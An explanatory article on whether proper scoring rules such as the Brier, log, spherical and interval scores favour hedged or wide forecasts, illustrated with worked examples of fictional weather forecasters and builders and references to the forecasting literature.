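# Do proper scoring rules reward wide, hedged forecasts over firm ones?

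## Four ways a forecast can be wide, and how forecasts are scored

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a probability forecast a numerical score based on what happened, designed so that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Meteorologists adopted such rules around 1950. Economists now use them to elicit people's beliefs, and public forecasting sites use them to compare their members. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) names two of these sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus.

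Whether a proper scoring rule favours a wide forecast depends on what makes the forecast wide, and "wide" can mean at least four different things. Suppose two people forecast whether a bill will pass this year. One says 70 per cent and the other says "10 to 90 per cent". If the bill fails, the first person looks wrong, while the second can hardly look wrong whatever happens, so it is easy to suspect that scoring rules are lenient towards cautious forecasts.

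### Four kinds of width

A forecast can be wide because its probability is near 50 per cent. Suppose one weather presenter puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 50 per cent and another puts it at 95. The first forecast is wide only in the sense that it favours neither outcome. It is still an exact number, and anyone can score it once the weather is known.

A forecast can be wide because it gives a broad interval for a quantity. One builder says a new kitchen will take between four and sixteen weeks, and a rival says between seven and nine. The unknown is a number of weeks rather than a yes or no. The first builder may still have a definite view, such as a 90 per cent probability that the true figure falls inside the interval.

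A probability can be given as a band from a preset list. A European medicine leaflet may describe headache as a "common" side effect, which means it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. The manufacturer might have a trial figure of 3 in 100 and still print "common", because regulators set the bands in advance. The width of the band therefore tells the patient little about how sure the manufacturer is.

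Finally, someone can hold, or at least report, a set of probabilities for one event. A wedding guest who barely knows the couple is asked how likely they are to still be married in thirty years, and answers "anything from 10 to 90 per cent". The guest won't pick one number or say whether 30 is a better answer than 60. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, meaning a set of probabilities with no weights assigned to its members. It resembles the builder's interval, but we can eventually check that interval against the number of weeks the kitchen took. With the marriage, we will learn only whether it lasted, not which probability was right.

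The guest isn't necessarily dodging the question. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who worked on the foundations of probability, wrote in *The measurement of belief* that almost everyone who has thought about measuring beliefs admits some unease about "always asking for the next decimal of accuracy".

Whether scoring favours a wide forecast depends on which of the four kinds it is. For the weather presenters, the usual scoring rules are enough to answer the question. The builder's interval needs a different rule, one that penalises width as well as missing the outcome. The leaflet's score depends largely on which number inside the band the scorer uses. The usual rules cannot score the wedding guest's set of probabilities until somebody turns it into a single probability, which the guest refused to do.

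### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule is any formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, while Waghmare and Ziegel, like most recent work, treat them as losses, so lower is better. The formulas that follow are losses.

Write *p* for the stated probability of an event, and let *x* equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two commonest rules for a yes-or-no event are then:

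Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

Log score = −ln *p* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain scores as follows.

| Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 |
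| No rain | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 |

The two columns are on different scales, so it means nothing that 1.20 is larger than 0.49. What does matter is how the rules behave at the extremes. A forecaster who says 100 per cent and sees a dry day takes a Brier loss of 1, the worst possible. The log loss for the same mistake is infinite. (In older papers the Brier figures are often twice as large, because the original formula added up the squared gap for "rain" and the squared gap for "no rain".)

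Before the outcome is known, forecasters can work out the loss they expect from any report they might make, by weighting the loss under each outcome by how likely they think that outcome is. Someone who believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance, and says so, expects a Brier loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A scoring rule is proper if no other report would give this person a lower expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report would give a higher one. In Waghmare and Ziegel's notation, with Q for the forecaster's belief, P for the report and S(P, Q) for the expected loss, the condition for a proper rule is

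S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and for a strictly proper rule the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. The word "strictly" does some work here. A rule that handed every forecaster a score of 5 regardless would count as proper, since nobody could gain by misreporting, but it would give nobody a reason to be truthful either. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper; the proof for the Brier score is short, and is easiest to follow in the case of rain.

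Many reasonable-looking formulas fail the test. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, examine the linear score, which is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If the same forecaster, who believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent, reports that belief honestly, the expected linear loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100 per cent lowers the expected loss to 0.30, because the loss is 0 if it rains and 1 if it does not. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that, under the linear score, a forecaster with any belief other than 50 per cent does best by claiming certainty in the more likely outcome. This improper rule therefore rewards overconfidence rather than hedging.

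Propriety concerns the score forecasters expect given their own beliefs, so on any one day someone who bluffs 100 per cent may still be lucky and score a perfect 0. There are also infinitely many strictly proper rules, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two of them can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. The choice between Brier and log can therefore decide which forecaster wins a comparison, although neither rule gives either of them a reason to lie.

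### Calibration, resolution and sharpness

A single score mixes together several virtues, and people who talk about good forecasting often have only one of them in mind.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 per cent chance, about 30 per cent of them happen. Resolution is how well the forecaster separates occasions when an event is likely from those when it is not. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. A probability of 95 per cent is sharper than one of 50, and a range of seven to nine weeks is sharper than one of four to sixteen. Gneiting and Raftery stress that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness therefore requires no skill, since someone who tossed a coin each morning to choose between forecasts of 0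 and 100 per cent would be as sharp as possible but have no resolution.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the Brier score, includes data that help to distinguish calibration from resolution. In one series of 85 forecasts, rain followed on 7 per cent of the occasions when the stated probability was below 20 per cent, and on half of the occasions when it was 80 per cent or more. The forecasts had some resolution, since rain was more frequent when the stated probability was high, but the high probabilities were poorly calibrated. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale, which can correct calibration after the forecasts are made but cannot add resolution.

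A smaller example from Brier shows the reverse. It lists ten actual forecasts, with rain on three occasions. A forecaster who had said 30 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated over the ten but would have had no resolution. That constant forecast has an average Brier loss of 0.21 on today's scale, while the real forecasts, which varied with the weather, averaged 0.095. Ten occasions are too few to prove anyone's skill, and Brier meant them only as an illustration, but they show why a calibration check alone is easy to pass. Anyone who knows the long-run frequency of rain can pass it by forecasting that frequency every day. The Brier score distinguishes that person from a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones.

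Gneiting and Raftery say the aim of probabilistic forecasting is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. On that view, a wide forecast has no merit in itself and is a fault only when the forecaster could have made it sharper and kept it calibrated.

### Hedging and honest uncertainty

Much of the complaint against wide forecasts is about hedging, a word with two meanings. Jolliffe and Stephenson, following an older usage in meteorology, call a forecast hedged whenever it differs from what the forecaster believes, so someone who believes 70 per cent and reports 100 is hedging. In everyday speech, hedging means reporting something less committed than one believes, and this narrower sense is the one that matters in a dispute about caution.

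Two presenters both announce a 70 per cent chance of rain. The first believes that figure. The second believes 95 per cent but says 70 because viewers sent angry letters the last time a weekend forecast to be wet stayed dry. Only the second is hedging, but both will receive the same score, and no viewer could tell from that one broadcast which of them was being straightforward. The hedge does, however, worsen the score the second presenter should expect. Given a belief of 95 per cent, saying 70 carries an expected Brier loss of 0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.11, roughly double the loss of about 0.05 expected from saying 95.

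The honest presenter expects a loss of 0.21, which is worse than either figure. The difference reflects how much each of them knows, or believes they know, about tomorrow. Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters who are unsure can expect worse scores than those who are justifiably sure. The rule guarantees only that unsure forecasters would, by their own beliefs, expect an even worse score if they pretended to be more or less certain than they are.

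### Where the rules came from

Concern about hedging led Glenn Brier, of the United States Weather Bureau, to develop the Brier score. By 1950, meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to check forecasts. Brier observed that under many existing schemes, a forecaster could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than what the weather would do. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and wanted a scoring method that would not push forecasters in any undesirable direction. He wrote that forecasters who thought they could beat his score by giving probabilities of only zero or one, when their skill did not justify it, were "fooling nobody but" themselves. Colleagues at the Bureau had already tried the score for several months on rain forecasts for six-hour periods. Some disliked it at first, which Brier attributed mostly to misunderstanding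 or to their disappointment at finding how seldom they could forecast rain with any confidence.

The log score has a separate origin in *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper based on a lecture that the statistician I. J. Good gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. The paper suggests a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and notes its connection with information theory. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy "apparently" coined the word "proper" for the general idea in a 1968 paper.

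In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage published a long paper on eliciting personal probabilities, in which he saw uses for proper scoring rules well beyond forecasting rain. Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the paper's closing section, quotes much of that section in the original English. Savage had in mind doctors, lawyers and geologists as well as weather forecasters, and thought experts' past opinions could help people choose which expert to consult. He also hoped to see the rules used in schools, and thought people could use them on themselves. He wrote that "vagueness is a major obstacle" to knowing one's own probabilities, and that those who had experimented with proper scoring rules generally felt that frequent practice helped against it, although he conceded that this would be hard to test.

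Savage was less hopeful about scoring opinions that determine whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a geologist may be asked whether there is oil at the bottom of a planned well. If the company will drill in any case, it can score the judgement once the well is finished. If it drills only when the geologist is optimistic, it never learns whether the pessimistic forecasts were right, so it can't score them. Savage thought this seemed an insurmountable obstacle to applying any proper scoring rule literally in many real decisions, and the only solution he suggested was to give the expert a share in the business.

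## A chance of rain: a middling probability against a firm one

Neither a 50 per cent nor a 95 per cent forecast of rain has an inherent advantage under the Brier score. A forecaster's expected loss depends on two factors that can be separated algebraically: how uncertain they are about the weather and how far their report differs from what they believe.

### Why honesty gives the lowest expected Brier loss

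Let *p* now stand for the probability of rain that the forecaster believes, and *q* for the probability they report. If it rains, the Brier loss is (1 − *q*)². If it stays dry, the loss is *q*². Weighting each loss by how likely the forecaster thinks it is gives an expected loss of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*²

Adding and subtracting *p*² rearranges this into

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

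The first part depends only on the belief, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The second part is the squared gap between report and belief, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The honest report therefore has a lower expected loss than any other, which means the Brier score is strictly proper.

For someone who believes 70 per cent, the first part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 50 adds 0.2² = 0.04, and so does reporting 90, so hedging by twenty points is penalised as much as exaggerating by twenty. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, derives the same formula with *p* as the true probability rather than a belief, and draws the same conclusion: the Brier score penalises errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction.

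Shading a forecast one percentage point away from what the forecaster believes adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss. Five points add 0.0025 and ten points add 0.01. The Brier score therefore gives forecasters no reason to hedge, but it only weakly discourages slight hedging. A presenter who wants to avoid complaints from viewers might accept an extra expected loss of 0.0025.

The first part of the formula is largest at a belief of 50 per cent, where it equals 0.25. A forecaster who says 50 per cent takes a loss of exactly 0.25 whether or not it rains. A middling forecast therefore avoids a very bad score but also rules out a good one.

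### An improper rule that rewards firm calls

Squaring the gap may look like a technical detail, but the proof depends on it. Without the square, the Brier score becomes the absolute error, the linear score that Jolliffe and Stephenson found to reward false certainty. Its expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

For a given belief, the expected loss is a straight line in *q*, and a sloping line is lowest at one of its ends. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 60 per cent expects a loss of 0.48 from saying 60 and 0.40 from saying 100, so they minimise their expected loss by saying 100.

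Under the absolute error, each point this forecaster adds to the report reduces the loss by 0.01 if it rains and increases it by 0.01 if it doesn't. Since rain is the more likely outcome, adding another point always lowers the expected loss. Under the Brier score, as the forecast nears 100, each extra point reduces the loss by less if it rains and increases it by more if it doesn't. For someone who believes the chance of rain is 60 per cent, the expected reduction and increase balance at exactly 60.

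Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, use the absolute error as their example of an improper rule, following a 1967 paper by the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein. If a weather service scored forecasters this way, a forecaster who thought rain barely more likely than not and one who was almost certain of it would both tell the public "100 per cent".

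### Four forecasters in one town

Suppose it rains in a town on 120 of 400 days, or 30 per cent. The morning charts indicate rain on 100 of the 400 days, and it rains on 90 of those. The charts indicate dry weather on the other 300 days, and it rains on 30 of those.

Ruth can't read the weather charts, but she knows how often it rains in the town, so she says 30 per cent every day. Tom can read them, and says 90 per cent on the 100 wet-looking days and 10 per cent on the rest. Helen knows everything Tom knows but dislikes sounding sure of herself, so she says 70 per cent when he says 90 and 30 per cent when he says 10. Karl knows it too, but thinks people want a definite answer, so he rounds Tom's numbers to 100 and 0.

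| Forecaster | Says | Average Brier loss | Average log loss | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30 every day | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Tom | 90 or 10 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Helen | 70 or 30 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Karl | 100 or 0 | 0.10 | infinite | 0.10 |

Tom's Brier figure, for example, comes from a loss of 0.01 on each of the 360 days when the weather did what the charts suggested and 0.81 on each of the other 40 days.

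Ruth and Tom are both perfectly calibrated. It rained on 30 per cent of the days when Ruth said 30, on 90 per cent of the days when Tom said 90, and on 10 per cent of the days when he said 10. Yet Tom's Brier loss is less than half of Ruth's, so the Brier score does not reward her forecasts for being moderate.

Helen's hedging makes her score 0.04 worse than Tom's, while Karl's exaggeration makes his only 0.01 worse. Karl beats Helen only because he moved each forecast by ten points and she moved hers by twenty. If she had said 80 and 20, they would have tied at 0.10.

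Karl ranks quite differently in the other two columns. Under the log score, a single dry day after a forecast of 100 per cent makes his average infinite, and later successes can't bring it down. Under the absolute error, Karl comes first, well ahead of Tom, whose forecasts were honest. Ruth could also lower her absolute error from 0.42 to 0.30 by forecasting a zero chance of rain every day.

### Murphy's decomposition

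In 1973, Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier loss splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

To calculate them, we first group the days by the forecaster's stated probability. For each group, we square the gap between that probability and the frequency of rain. The calibration error is the average of these squares, weighted by the number of days in each group. Meteorologists often call it "reliability", which is confusing because a low figure is good. Resolution is the same kind of average, but it uses the gap between each group's frequency of rain and the overall frequency. Base uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, which in this town is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It depends on the climate, so no forecaster can change it.

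For Tom, the frequency of rain is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, compared with 0.3 overall. His resolution is therefore ¼ × 0.6² + ¾ × 0.2² = 0.12.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tom | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Helen | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Karl | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Helen and Karl have the same resolution as Tom because they also separate the wet-looking days from the dry-looking ones, though they attach the wrong probabilities to them. Anyone with a record of Helen's forecasts could learn to read her 70 as 90 and her 30 as 10, and would then have Tom's forecasts. This correction can't work for Ruth, because her forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to verifying probability forecasts, describe the same limit on statistical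 correction.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score, not just the Brier score, has a calibration part and a resolution part, and that a better-informed forecaster does better on the resolution part. An informed forecaster's advantage over someone in Ruth's position therefore holds under the log score as well as the Brier score.

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns that a decomposition calculated from a sample overstates how good the forecasts could become after recalibration, because the corrected probabilities are tested on the same days used to calculate them. In an extreme case, a forecaster never states the same probability twice, so each group of days with the same forecast contains only one day, on which it either rained or did not. Correcting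 each forecast to the frequency of rain in its group then gives a perfect score in hindsight but does not help forecast tomorrow's weather.

### What a calibration check misses

If the town judged its forecasters on calibration alone, Ruth and Tom would tie for first, Karl would come third and Helen last. Yet anyone planning a picnic would learn something from Karl or Helen and nothing from Ruth. The suspicion that scoring is lenient towards cautious forecasters is justified in this case, because Ruth ranks above two people who know more than she does but express it imperfectly.

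A calibration check can also miss deliberate hedging. Suppose Tom's employer pays him only for calibration, and Tom prefers to avoid firm forecasts. He says 50 per cent on his 100 wet-looking days and on 100 of the dry-looking ones. It rains on 90 of the first hundred and 10 of the second, which is half of the 200 days. On the remaining 200 days he says 10 per cent, and it rains on 20 of them. He is still perfectly calibrated, although on 200 days he said 50 per cent when he believed either 90 or 10. His Brier loss, however, rises from 0.09 to 0.17 because his resolution drops from 0.12 to 0.04.

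Hedging can therefore worsen either calibration or resolution. Helen's hedging causes calibration error because she moved all the forecasts of each kind by the same amount. Tom's only reduces resolution, because he grouped together days he could have told apart. The full Brier score penalises both, but a check of calibration alone would miss Tom's hedging.

### Does avoiding the extremes pay?

A common belief in forecasting is that cautious forecasts score better, even under the Brier score. Wilson and Ebert, who worked at Canadian and Australian weather research centres, repeat it in a guide to hedging. They write that probability forecasts that avoid the extremes "often receive more favorable scores", especially under quadratic rules such as Brier's, which heavily penalize extreme forecasts that turn out wrong.

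Whether a middling probability scores better than a firm one depends on how often the firm forecasts are right. Suppose two forecasters each give a 95 per cent chance of rain on certain days, and it rains on 75 per cent of the first forecaster's days and 95 per cent of the second's. The table shows the average Brier loss for each if they say 95 per cent or give a milder probability.

| Report | Rain follows 75% of the time | Rain follows 95% of the time |
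|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.228 | 0.048 |
| 85 | 0.198 | 0.058 |
| 75 | 0.188 | 0.088 |
| 55 | 0.228 | 0.208 |

The overconfident forecaster improves their score by lowering the forecast to 75%, but lowering it further makes the score worse again. At 55%, the forecast is as far below 75% as it originally was above it, so the loss is the same as at the start. The calibrated colleague's score gets worse each time they lower their forecast.

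Hedging is therefore good advice for overconfident forecasters, but they don't know that they are overconfident. If they believe the chance of rain is 95%, they expect to score best by saying 95%. If they find from their records that it rains only three times in four when they say 95%, they should change their belief, and when they then say 75%, they are reporting what they think.

Wilson and Ebert themselves explain the gain in much this way, with forecasters in mind who would otherwise have to answer yes or no. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 60 per cent but has to say "rain" expects a Brier loss of 0.40, which falls to 0.24 if they may say 60 per cent. For someone who believes the chance is 90 per cent, the loss falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. Wilson and Ebert say the score improves in both cases because forecasters can report what they believe, not because they have found a way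 to "play the score".

Wilson and Ebert also quote Murphy and Epstein's 1967 paper for the older meteorological sense of hedging, which covers any gap between belief and forecast. They note that a flat "it will rain" nearly always counts as hedging under this definition, since nobody is ever quite certain of tomorrow's weather, while a forecast of 50 per cent from someone who believes 50 does not. The definition therefore makes Karl a hedger as well as Helen.

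The lore is partly right, since caution does reduce the risk of a terrible score on a single day. If Tom says 90 and the day is dry, he loses 0.81, while Helen, who said 70, loses only 0.49. But on wet days, which are nine times as common, she loses 0.09 to his 0.01. A risk-averse forecaster might accept that trade-off, but it still makes the average score worse.

### Which way each rule leans

The Brier score penalizes a forecast equally for being five points too high or five points too low, but some other proper rules do not. Savage argued in 1971 that any reason for choosing among the rules must come from the ways real people fall short of the ideal. Machete takes up this suggestion by asking which of two equal and opposite errors each rule penalizes less.

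Besides the Brier and log scores, Machete considers the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. For a yes-or-no event, this score is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), with a minus sign in front so that lower is better. The next table shows how much various reports add to the expected loss of someone who believes the probability is 90 per cent.

| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical |
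|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.0081 | 0.031 | 0.0065 |
| 85 | 0.0025 | 0.011 | 0.0019 |
| 95 | 0.0025 | 0.021 | 0.0015 |
| 99 | 0.0081 | 0.144 | 0.0046 |

When the chance of rain is 90 per cent, exaggerating by five points raises the expected loss under the log score about twice as much as hedging by five, and exaggerating by nine raises it nearly five times as much as hedging by nine. This is because the log score depends on the ratio between probabilities. Moving the forecast from 90 to 95 halves the probability left for a dry day, from 10 per cent to 5, which adds 0.69 to the loss if the day is dry. Moving it from 90 to 85 raises that probability by only half, to 15 per cent, which reduces the loss on a dry day by 0.41.

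The spherical score, by contrast, slightly favours the exaggerated report of 95 over the hedged report of 85. Machete explains this with geometry. If the belief is drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (0.9, 0.1), and each report is drawn the same way, the expected spherical loss grows with the angle between the belief and the report. The arrow for 95 is about 3.3 degrees from the belief and the arrow for 85 is about 3.7 degrees from it, so 95 has the smaller expected loss.

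Machete proves that these patterns are general. When two reports miss the true probability by the same number of points in opposite directions, the one nearer 50 per cent has the lower expected loss under the log score, and the firmer one has the lower expected loss under the spherical score. Under the Brier score, their expected losses are equal. If the true probability is exactly 50 per cent, they are equal under all three rules.

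A wider forecast doesn't always do better under the log score. If two forecasts err on the same side, the one nearer the true probability has the lower expected loss, so when the true probability is 90%, a report of 85% beats one of 75%. A small exaggeration can also beat a larger hedge. By Machete's formula, a report of just under 94% has about the same expected loss as one of 85%, and any report between 90% and that figure has a lower expected loss.

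The choice of score matters somewhat in practice because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Two people who miss the true probability by equal amounts in opposite directions would have the same expected score on Good Judgment Open but not on Metaculus.

Machete rejects the idea that people scored by the log rule should shade their forecasts towards 50. He says that the results describe honest forecasters who happen to be mistaken, and do not recommend dishonesty. Even doubt about a probability gives a forecaster no reason to shade it. Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether the chance of rain is 85 or 95 per cent, and gives each figure equal weight. For any report, the expected loss depends only on the average of the two, so the best report is 90 under the log score, as it is under every strictly proper rule. If the forecaster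 thinks 85 is more likely than 95, the average is below 90, and that lower figure is the best report.

A rule's lean toward wide or firm forecasts matters instead to the person choosing the rule. Machete suggests the log score for forecasts of drought in Britain, where understating a rare danger could leave water companies unprepared, and the spherical score for inflation, where overstating the chance of extreme price rises could start a panic. Machete doesn't estimate how much harm either mistake would do, and the examples only illustrate how one might choose a rule.

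Whether two errors are "equal and opposite" depends on how they are measured. Someone who believes 90 per cent is giving odds of 9 to 1. Doubling the odds produces a report of about 94.7 per cent, and halving them produces one of about 81.8 per cent. These errors are equal in odds, but the bolder report receives a smaller penalty under the log score, 0.018 against 0.026, and also under the Brier score. The log score's bias towards caution and the Brier score's neutrality both depend on measuring errors in percentage points.

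### The same question for a quantity

The same ambiguity explains an apparent conflict between Machete and a later paper. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) study forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. They compare a distribution that is too wide by some factor with one that is too narrow by the same factor.

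At least two scores extend the Brier score to such forecasts. The quadratic score uses the height of the forecast's probability curve. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, scoring the chance that the temperature is at most 10 degrees, at most 11, and so on. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that, between a forecast that is too narrow and one that is too wide, the CRPS gives the lower expected loss to the narrow one and the quadratic score gives it to the wide one. The spherical score treats them equally.

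Their proof also shows how strongly each score favors erring wide or narrow. Suppose the right spread for tomorrow's temperature is 2 degrees. Under the CRPS, stating a spread of 4 degrees adds exactly twice as much loss as stating 1 degree. Under the quadratic score, it adds exactly half as much.

For most of the families of distributions that Buchweitz and colleagues examine, including the bell-shaped normal distribution, the log score gives the wider forecast the lower loss. For one family it gives the narrower forecast the lower loss, and for another the two losses are equal. In the temperature example, with normal distributions, the extra log loss is about 0.32 for the spread of 4 degrees and 0.81 for the spread of 1.

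Machete, who also considered forecasts of a quantity, had found that the CRPS and the quadratic score favour neither more nor less uncertainty, while the spherical score favours less. The two papers' results are compatible because they compare different errors. Machete adds an error to the probability curve and subtracts the same error from it, while Buchweitz and colleagues multiply and divide the spread. Comparing spreads bears more directly on whether scoring favours wide forecasts.

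These effects also appear in real forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored ten leading teams that predicted weekly Covid-19 deaths in American states between 2020 and 2023. The four teams with the widest forecasts all ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS, and two places higher on average. The four with the narrowest forecasts all ranked at least as high under the CRPS as under the log score, and 1.75 places higher on average. The same combined forecast came first under both rules. Ten teams is a small sample, and the researchers had to reconstruct full distributions from the points the teams submitted, but a retail sales competition showed a similar pattern.

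A test on 30 climate models isolates the effect more cleanly. Wherever a model's distribution of summer maximum temperatures was too wide, the researchers made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average error underlying the CRPS fell for all 30 models. The reverse change, making distributions that were too narrow too wide by the same factor, lowered the average error underlying the log score for all 30. Neither change brought the spread closer to the true spread, measured as a ratio.

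Buchweitz and colleagues also argue that forecasters can sometimes hedge a proper score. They imagine a forecaster who knows exactly how variable a quantity has been, but suspects that its spread may grow or shrink by a given factor, with either change equally likely. If the forecaster may report only a distribution of the same shape as before, repeating the old spread is generally not the best choice. For instance, suppose the distributions are normal, the old spread was 2 degrees, and the true spread is now equally likely to be 1 degree or 4. Under the log score, the best single spread to report is about 2.9 degrees.

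This is hedging only if the forecaster's "opinion" is the old distribution, but someone who expects the spread to change doesn't believe the old distribution describes tomorrow. As the paper acknowledges, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the mixture of the possible distributions, each weighted by its probability. That mixture is what the forecaster believes if they know those weights. The extra width arises because the forecaster can't report the mixture itself. The rain forecaster can, because a mixture of 85 and 95 per cent is another probability.

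## A 90 per cent interval around a number

Few people who forecast a quantity write down a whole distribution. The cautious kitchen builder, for instance, gave only a 90 per cent range of four to sixteen weeks. The obvious check is to collect many of the builder's ranges and work out what share contained the true value. Psychologists call this share the hit rate, and statisticians often call it coverage. A calibrated forecaster's hit rate should settle near 90 per cent.

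### How to fake a hit rate

Suppose a quiz asks for 90 per cent intervals for the lengths of ten rivers. A contestant who knows nothing about rivers answers "between zero and a million kilometres" nine times and "between one and two millimetres" once. Nine of the ten intervals contain the true length, so the hit rate is exactly 90 per cent, although the answers contain no useful information about the rivers.

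A well-calibrated expert will often look miscalibrated over ten forecasts. If each of ten intervals has a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth, independently of the others, exactly nine will contain it only 39 per cent of the time. All ten will contain it 35 per cent of the time, and seven or fewer will contain it 7 per cent of the time. A short record is therefore weak evidence of calibration, and people who forecast dates for advances in AI may wait years for even ten answers.

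Paying people for each hit would make matters worse, since the contestant would then give the million-kilometre answer every time.

### Charging for width

The interval score avoids this by charging for width as well as for misses:

Interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × *d*

Here *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and *d* is how far the outcome falls outside it, or zero if it falls inside. α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval. For a 90 per cent interval α is 0.1, so each unit of *d* carries a penalty of 20. For a 50 per cent interval the penalty is 4, because the forecaster has claimed a much lower probability that the outcome will fall inside.

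Suppose both builders from the opening example claim 90 per cent confidence. If the kitchen takes eight weeks, the cautious builder (four to sixteen weeks) loses 12 and the rival (seven to nine) loses 2. If it takes ten weeks, the cautious builder still loses 12, but the rival loses 2 + 20 × 1 = 22. The rival does better if the actual time falls within the rival's range or misses it by less than half a week.

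Suppose the gap between tomorrow's noon temperature and the seasonal average follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Maya, Oscar and Wendy all know this and nothing else about tomorrow. Each gives a range for the gap and calls it a 90 per cent interval. Maya's range extends 1.645 degrees either side of zero, which leaves out 5 per cent of the probability at each end. Oscar's extends 1 degree either side, and Wendy's extends 3.

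A fourth forecaster, Ines, has a pressure chart that explains part of the gap. She uses it to make a new central estimate each day, and her remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of only 0.6 degrees. Her honest 90 per cent interval therefore extends 0.99 degrees either side of that estimate.

For an interval of ±*c* around zero, the expected loss is

2*c* + 40 × [φ(*c*) − *c*(1 − Φ(*c*))]

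where φ(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at *c* and 1 − Φ(*c*) is the chance of an outcome above *c*. The part in square brackets is the average overshoot beyond one end, and the 40 covers two ends at 20 each. For Ines, every figure shrinks by a factor of 0.6.

| Forecaster | Interval | Hit rate | Width | Average penalty for misses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | ±1 | 68% | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
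| Maya | ±1.645 | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| Wendy | ±3 | 99.7% | 6.00 | 0.02 | 6.02 |
| Ines | ±0.99 around her own estimate | 90% | 1.97 | 0.50 | 2.48 |

Maya's interval has the lowest expected penalty for anyone who knows only what she knows. Suppose Oscar moves his upper end outward by a tenth of a degree. The extra width always adds 0.1 to his penalty. It also reduces his penalty by up to 20 × 0.1 = 2 whenever the temperature falls beyond that end, which happens 16 per cent of the time, so the average reduction is about 0.3. Widening lowers the expected penalty until the chance of an outcome beyond the end falls to 1 in 20, where the two effects balance. Maya's upper end is at that point, and the same reasoning fixes her lower one. Wendy's interval extends far beyond Maya's, so she is penalised for extra width that almost never reduces her penalty for a miss.

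Oscar and Ines give narrow intervals of nearly the same width. Ines knows enough to justify hers, but Oscar overstates what he knows, so his expected loss is more than double hers.

A dishonest interval half as wide as Maya's has an expected loss of 6.27, and one twice as wide has 6.58. In this example, then, the 90 per cent interval score penalises overconfidence slightly less than excessive caution when the width is wrong by the same factor. Buchweitz and colleagues found something similar for the CRPS.

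The rule also assumes that everyone means the same thing by "a 90 per cent interval". Many different ranges have a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth, and the interval score is designed for the central one, which leaves a 5 per cent chance on each side. A forecaster might reasonably prefer to give the shortest such range, which usually differs from the central one for a lopsided quantity like a building delay. In *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2020) prove that no scoring rule can make the shortest interval the uniquely best honest answer for forecasters in general. Anyone using the interval score therefore needs to tell forecasters to give the central interval.

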